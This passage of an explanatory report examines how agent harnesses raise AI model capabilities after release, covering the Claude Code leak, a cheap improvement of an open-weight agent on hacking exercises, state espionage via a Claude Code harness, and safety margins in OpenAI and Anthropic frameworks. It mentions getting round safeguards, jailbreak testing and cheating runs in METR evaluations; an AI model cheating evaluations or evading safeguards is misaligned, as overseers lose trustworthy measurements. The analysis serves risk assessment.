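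The main counterexample is *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents handle constraints. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher in the open harness Cline than in OpenCode, while GLM-5.1 scored only 0.5 points higher. The paper does not test whether these differences are statistically significant. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 2.9 points lower in Cline, so DeepSeek appears to catch up by more than 13 points when both models move from OpenCode to Cline. But a GPT-5.4 user could stay with OpenCode, so the fair comparison uses each model's better harness. DeepSeek then catches up by at most 10.5 points.

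### The Claude Code leak

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, one of the most widely used commercial harnesses. According to *Inside Claude Code*, version 2.1.88 included a source map, a file that lets anyone recover the readable source code from the scrambled version that companies distribute. It exposed more than 512,000 lines. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on 31 March, and that copies of the whole program appeared on GitHub within hours. Users had made more than 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic removed it.

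An open rewrite began the same day. *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026) describes a project to build better harness tools, not just archive the leaked code, and claims that 50,000 people bookmarked the project within two hours. Bookmarks indicate attention, but not how many people used the software or how well it worked.

The leak did not include the weights of any Claude model. Fortune reporter Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that competitors could study the harness to improve their own products. A security researcher told Nolan that the leak might also help sophisticated attackers get around Anthropic's safeguards, which is a separate danger from making other models more capable. An early version of Claude Code had already leaked in February 2025.

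Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the leak affected open harnesses, but some evidence suggests it added little to their coding scores. In METR's test the month before the leak, Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a plain loop. Outsiders could also run other models in Claude Code without its source code. Liu and Han later found that Claude Code had no consistent advantage over two open harnesses, though by then the developers of those harnesses had had months to borrow from the leaked code.

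Competitors adopt each other's designs. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that OpenAI's Codex had adopted Claude Code's plugin format and its names for hooks, the points where users can run their own code. But programmers need to know these interfaces to write extensions, so Codex's developers could copy them without a leak.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that companies may need to protect harnesses as carefully as model weights. A leaked harness that works with any model could improve many models at once, while a thief who steals one that works well only with its developer's own model needs the weights too. A company can also make its harness depend on online services that it controls, so that the code is less useful on its own.

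### A $36 improvement on security exercises

Hacking exercises suit a low-compute search for better results because success is easy to check. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent succeeds if it finds a hidden piece of text. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly from Princeton University, examines how far someone could improve an open-weight agent at such exercises with very little computing power and no help from experts or stronger models.

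The researchers used an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion parameters in an existing harness, and limited computing to eight hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. They tried five approaches: allowing more attempts, allowing longer attempts, revising the prompts, revising the harness's procedure, and fine-tuning the model on its own successes, which is the only one that changes the weights. They tested the model on 36 exercises from a competition for high-school students and had a separate set of 54 for development.

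The original agent solved 58% of the test exercises on average in a single attempt. The best approach within the budget was to revise the prompt after each failure. This cost less than $36 and improved the success rate by more than 40%, which implies a rate above 81%.

This improvement is large for the price, but much of it comes from extra attempts, since the improved agent got several and the original only one. If all the exercises were equally hard and attempts were independent, a second attempt alone would raise the success rate from 58% to 82%. Real exercises differ in difficulty, so repetition alone achieves less than that, and revising the prompt worked better than repetition in the study.

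An attacker often can't retry freely. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that can be reset, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, from those that record failed attempts, such as a login page that locks an account. An attacker with only one attempt would have to improve the agent beforehand, which the study found more expensive. The result is therefore most relevant to work that people can rehearse offline. It may also understate what a capable group could do, because the researchers excluded expert help and web browsing.

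Outsiders have also built harnesses for real attacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that GTG-1002, a group it linked to the Chinese state, had built one around Claude Code and used it for espionage against about 30 organisations.

### Wider access and a continuing lead

An improvement that helps small actors usually helps large ones too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out this argument for the cost of training. They point out that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Falling costs have two effects:

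- **The access effect.** More people can afford to reach a given level of performance.
- **The performance effect.** Anyone who keeps spending the same amount reaches a higher level than before.

The biggest spenders tend to reach each new ability first, and others follow as costs fall. The leaders can stay ahead even while everyone else's models improve.

The same reasoning applies to harnesses. Suppose a leading model solves 80% of a set of tasks, an open-weight model solves 69%, and someone publishes a harness that adds 7 points to each. The open-weight model now solves 76%, so any use that requires a score of 75% has become available to everyone. But the leading model now solves 87%, so its lead is still 11 points.

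Harnesses can widen access faster than training methods because they can improve models that people already have. A cheaper training method helps a small actor only after someone has trained a new model with it. In the view of Pilz and colleagues, governments and companies can prepare defences in the time between a leading developer's discovery of a harmful ability and its spread. A good harness could shorten that time considerably. Pilz and colleagues also warn that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only after a model is widely available, so the developer might not be the one to discover them.

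Their argument has an important exception when performance cannot rise much further, because the leader then gains little from each improvement and others catch up. Kimi K3 seems to have nearly caught up with Claude Opus 5 on *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, where it was less than 2 points behind across all the tasks, but it was 10 points behind on the 51 hardest. The narrow gap on the full set partly reflects tasks that are too easy to separate the models. Even a narrow lead may matter a great deal in a direct contest, such as one between an attacker and a defender.

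Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone benefits equally from each improvement, but then acknowledge that leading companies increasingly keep their methods secret. They also note that releasing a model's weights spares everyone else the cost of training. How widely the gains from harnesses spread therefore depends largely on whether the best harnesses stay private and whether they work with other developers' models.

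### Will harnesses concentrate the industry?

Gundlach and colleagues think harnesses are more likely to concentrate the industry, but they take seriously the possibility that cheap harnesses could weaken the leading companies by making inexpensive models good enough for more jobs. They present their view as speculation and give three reasons for expecting concentration.

Harnesses may help expensive models more than cheap ones, which would increase the return on a large training budget. The researchers who suggest this say their own data cannot show it, and other evidence is mixed. Starace found the largest gap for a strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, though the tools probably caused much of it. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the weakest of the three open-weight models gained most from a better harness, which fits Fan and colleagues' results for file tools.

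Their second reason is cost. Companies may spend heavily on computing to find better designs, and future harnesses may run many models on each task. The cost of finding a design protects a company only while the design stays secret, and the harness may also work with other models. A maths harness that *Meta-Harness* selected with one open-weight model also helped four others. High running costs are a longer-lasting barrier, because every user has to pay them.

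The third reason is that a developer can fit its model and harness to each other, as Anthropic can with Claude and Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with Apple's ability to favour its own apps, and suggest that a new Claude model might even do worse in other companies' harnesses.

Liu and Han's results partly test this. On 391 mostly easier coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code's lead of about 2 points is probably real but small. On the 45 hardest tasks, the model solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. So fitting the model and harness to each other seems to have given Anthropic little advantage in fixing bugs. It may matter more on other kinds of tasks, since Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code at reproducing the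 results of scientific papers.

For coding, a secret harness therefore seems to give a leading company little protection, much less than its better model and its ability to pay for inference.

### Could a better harness close the gap?

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four months. AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks. A harness could close that gap if it added as many benchmark points as models gain in that time.

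Claude models gained 2.7 points a month on SWE-bench Verified during 2025. At that rate, four months equals about 11 points and seven months about 19. DeepSeek R1-0528's 25-point gap was larger than either, and the 10.5 points that DeepSeek-V3.2 gained from Cline would almost cover four months. The gains of 0.2 to 1.7 points in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* would cover less than a month, although scores near 100% leave little room for a harness to add more. The rate comes from one coding benchmark, so it gives only a rough idea of the gain needed on hacking tasks.

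The two large gains came from replacing a harness that suited the model badly. If testers estimate the lag by running an open-weight model in an unsuitable harness, they will overstate how far behind it is. An error as large as the one for R1-0528 would add about nine months at the same rate, more than the entire estimated lag.

A harness can also make an ability freely available sooner without helping open-weight models catch up with the leader. Suppose a closed model reaches some level of ability today, and open-weight models would reach it in four months. A harness that adds 7 points to open-weight models brings that date forward by about two and a half months, so they get there in about six weeks. If the harness also adds 7 points to the closed model, the leader is still four months ahead. Someone worried about a particular dangerous ability should care mainly about the earlier date,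 while a company worried about competition should care more about the unchanged lead.

No one has yet made the measurement that would settle whether better harnesses narrow or widen the gap between open-weight and closed models. Researchers would need to run a frozen model of each kind in the best harnesses from its release date and in the best ones from a year later, then compare how much the two models gained. They would have to keep inference spending equal and put the same effort into fitting the harnesses to each model.

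Liu and Han's experiment offers the closest comparison, because it ran downloadable models and a leading closed one in the same harnesses. On the hardest tasks, Qwen3.8-27B solved between 14 and 20 of about 45, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38, so none of the three harnesses brought Qwen near Claude. But the harnesses all date from the same few months, and spending varied. For hacking, the Princeton study improved an open-weight model but had no closed one for comparison, so its results don't show how much of AISI's four-to-seven-month gap a new harness would close.

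## Safety margins and repeat testing after release

A developer partly bases its decision on whether to release a model on scores that testers obtained with particular harnesses by a particular date. Users then keep improving their own harnesses, so a model that was below a danger threshold at release can cross it later.

METR recommends that testers allow for later capability gains with a safety margin, treating a model as dangerous while its score is some way below the threshold. The margin has to cover any capability the developer adds before the next round of tests, as well as any that malicious or reckless outsiders could add, especially if they steal the weights.

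### A worked margin

Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards once it solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A new model solves 38%, so it can gain just under 12 points and stay below that threshold. If the developer expects better harnesses to add 8 points before the next test, the predicted score is 46%, and the model can be released without the extra safeguards. If the expected gain is 15 points, the predicted score is 53%, and the developer should add the safeguards before release.

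Both the score and the expected gain are uncertain. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, the best score had a margin of error of 6 points either way, and the 8-point gain from the harness had a margin of about 8. Suppose the developer's score and its 8-point forecast have the same margins. If the two errors are independent, the combined margin is √(6² + 8²) = 10 points, so a predicted score of 46% has a range of 36% to 56%. The table shows the resulting chance of crossing the threshold, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve.

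| Expected gain | Predicted score | Chance of passing 50% before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 46% | 22% |
| 12 points | 50% | 50% |
| 15 points | 53% | 72% |

To cut the chance to 5% with an expected gain of 8 points, the developer would need a measured score of about 34% or lower. The margin would be 16 points, with 8 for the expected gain and 8 for the errors. The acceptable chance depends on how much harm the ability could do.

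The expected gain is the hardest number to choose. Outsiders added 17 points to GPT-4 Turbo's coding score, which would have exceeded the 12 points in the example, but successive releases of Qwen Code did not measurably improve a frozen model's score. Both results come from bug-fixing tasks, and gains on dangerous tasks could be larger or smaller.

### Users who outspend the testers

The margin also has to allow for people who spend more on inference than the testers did. If each doubling of the budget adds 2.7 points, as it did for Greenblatt's GPT-4o harness, someone who spends 22 times the tested budget will gain 12 points without improving the harness. *Beyond Success Rate* found that scores on the Cybench hacking challenges also kept rising with the budget.

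On other tasks, extra tokens soon stop helping much. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget it had used up to then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It estimated the scores at smaller budgets from the same runs, counting any run that had not yet finished as a failure. Any tester can plot score against budget this way without more runs. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, a determined user could probably get a higher one, and the margin needs to be larger.

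### Hosted models and open weights

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, so its margin only has to last until the next test. If harnesses add 8 points every six months, the model in the example will score 46% at its next test. The developer can then see that another 8 points would take it past the threshold, and can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model.

The developer of an open-weight model can't recall it, so the margin has to cover every improvement anyone will make for as long as people use the model. At 8 points every six months, the model would reach 50% after nine months. Gains may shrink as people find the easy improvements first, but even if each six-month gain were half the previous one, they would add up to almost 16 points (8 + 4 + 2 and so on), and the score would approach 54%. Before any allowance for error, the developer could therefore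 host a model that scored just under 42%, but could release a model's weights only if it scored 34% or less.

Testing an open-weight model again is still worthwhile, because the result can warn the people who have to defend against it.

The safety margin for open weights must also include fine-tuning. Lifland and colleagues argued that any risk assessment of open or stolen weights should count later enhancements of this kind, and they wanted researchers to measure the resulting gains on benchmarks of dangerous abilities.

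A hosted model can suddenly become an open one if its weights are stolen. A developer that relies on a small safety margin because its model is hosted is therefore also relying on its ability to protect the weights.

### A margin measured in time

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025 shows how testers can calculate a margin from past progress. METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months, either by speeding up AI research more than tenfold or by acquiring and defending the resources to run on their own. It extrapolated from the model's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in three steps:

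1. It resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible values for the model's time horizon and for the growth rate of the horizons of OpenAI's models.
2. It started the growth 60 days before the model's release, in case OpenAI had already been using a similarly capable model internally.
3. It took a value near the top of the resulting range, higher than 97.5% of the projections.

This gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose either danger, so it concluded that the risk was low.

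A margin this wide also leaves room for many errors in the test. The measured horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR left out seven faulty tasks, and to 3 hours 50 minutes when it counted cheating runs as successes. Neither change would have altered the conclusion. But METR warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend, and it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

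METR's forecast covers both new models and better harnesses for the current one. If most of the past growth came from new weights, a frozen model needs a smaller safety margin than the forecast implies. Nobody has measured a comparable growth rate for harnesses alone, so testers cannot yet calculate that margin the same way.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

In 2024, OpenAI accepted that models need repeat testing after training. GPT-4's scores on SWE-bench Lite had ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness, and OpenAI concluded that risk assessments must consider what outsiders might add to a model.

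OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's current rules for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in one of these fields needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development.

The framework is fairly demanding about elicitation. OpenAI commits to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings, with "the best presently-available scaffolds". If it plans to release the weights, the tests should include fine-tuning. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", partly because harnesses keep improving.

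However, OpenAI does not turn this lower bound into a number. It says it incorporates the uncertainty into its assessments, and its Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, weighs the evidence as a whole. An outsider who knows the score and the threshold can't tell how large a gain OpenAI has allowed for.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI again names progress in harnesses as a source of uncertainty, and promises "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Its example is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever OpenAI cannot rule that out. OpenAI must also record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold, which could include the arrival of a much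 better harness.

The two frameworks respond differently to changes after release.

| Event | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI updates a model | New review if the update could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address | Possible light test |
| OpenAI releases weights or allows fine-tuning | New review if the earlier reports no longer apply | Not listed as a trigger |
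| An outsider publishes a better harness | OpenAI reassesses its tests "as needed" | Possible light test if OpenAI has reason to believe the risk has materially changed |
| Six months pass | No fixed date for a retest | OpenAI decides whether to update its reports on its most capable models |

Neither framework obliges OpenAI to retest a model because an outsider has published a better harness. OpenAI has to notice the harness and judge that it matters. The six-month review would catch some of what OpenAI misses, but OpenAI can skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, and it may not know whether they have until it runs the tests. A harness such as Poetiq's can also appear within days of the model it improves, so six months is a long time to wait.

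These rules may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version between 7 October and 9 November.

### Anthropic's case-by-case arguments

Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the stricter industry-wide recommendations regardless of what competitors do.

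Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. For chemical and biological weapons, the argument has to cover people who use the product and people who steal the weights. For the most serious weapons, it must also cover well-funded teams that modify the model. A convincing argument would have to account for what such teams could build around the model, so it would need something like a margin, even if nobody stated it in points.

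In an argument, a developer can account for evidence that a fixed score would miss, such as a new harness that works only on one kind of task. But outsiders cannot check in advance whether the developer will allow for enough improvement. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports, with some redactions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic has since given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request an external review of the reports.

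Anthropic also plans continuous work on jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The work includes having staff attack the safeguards and rewarding outsiders who find weaknesses. It tests whether the safeguards still hold, but not how much the model could do in a better harness if someone got past them.

One of Anthropic's thresholds depends much less on the choice of harness. Anthropic will treat AI research as dramatically accelerated if it sees or expects the pace of AI progress to double, and AI's own contribution plausibly explains much of the change. Any speed-up from a harness that made models better researchers would count, whoever wrote the harness. But the acceleration may be under way before anyone recognises it.

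### Do margins block harmless releases?

One objection to margins is that they rest on guesses and will hold back models that never become dangerous. In the worked example, the model that passes narrowly has a 22% chance of crossing the threshold before its next test. If a developer withheld every such model, almost four in five would have been withheld unnecessarily.

The developer of a hosted model can accept a smaller margin at first and tighten monitoring or access rules later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post that criticises parts of the framework, makes a similar point about hacking and biological or chemical misuse. A developer can withdraw a hosted model that people are clearly misusing, and small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse does.

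That reply is weaker for the most serious harms. OpenAI tracks a danger under its framework only if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Withdrawing the model after such an attack would not undo the harm. Monitoring can also be slow to stop lesser harms. The espionage group GTG-1002 had targeted about 30 organisations before Anthropic reported on it.

However, a developer can still release a hosted model that fails to clear its margin, with the safeguards it would otherwise have added later. Overcautious filters will then block some harmless requests, but that is a much smaller loss to users than not having the model. Caution can also prove justified. OpenAI first warned that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company concluded after further tests that the model had reached it. This is only one case, and the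 evidence came from OpenAI's own testing before release, not from an outsider's harness.

Open weights strengthen both the objection and the reason for caution. Because users can remove the safeguards, a developer has to withhold a model that fails to clear its margin, even from people who would have used it harmlessly. But if the developer releases the weights and the margin turns out to be too small, it can't tighten the restrictions afterward.

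Holding back one model also achieves less if another developer soon releases something similar, and Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Under its own rules, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor.

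A developer can replace some of the guesswork with evidence by hosting a model for several months before deciding whether to release the weights. During that time, it can run the best new harnesses on the frozen model and measure whether they raise scores on dangerous tasks by, say, 2 points or 15. It would still have to estimate the effects of fine-tuning and of harnesses that nobody has written yet.
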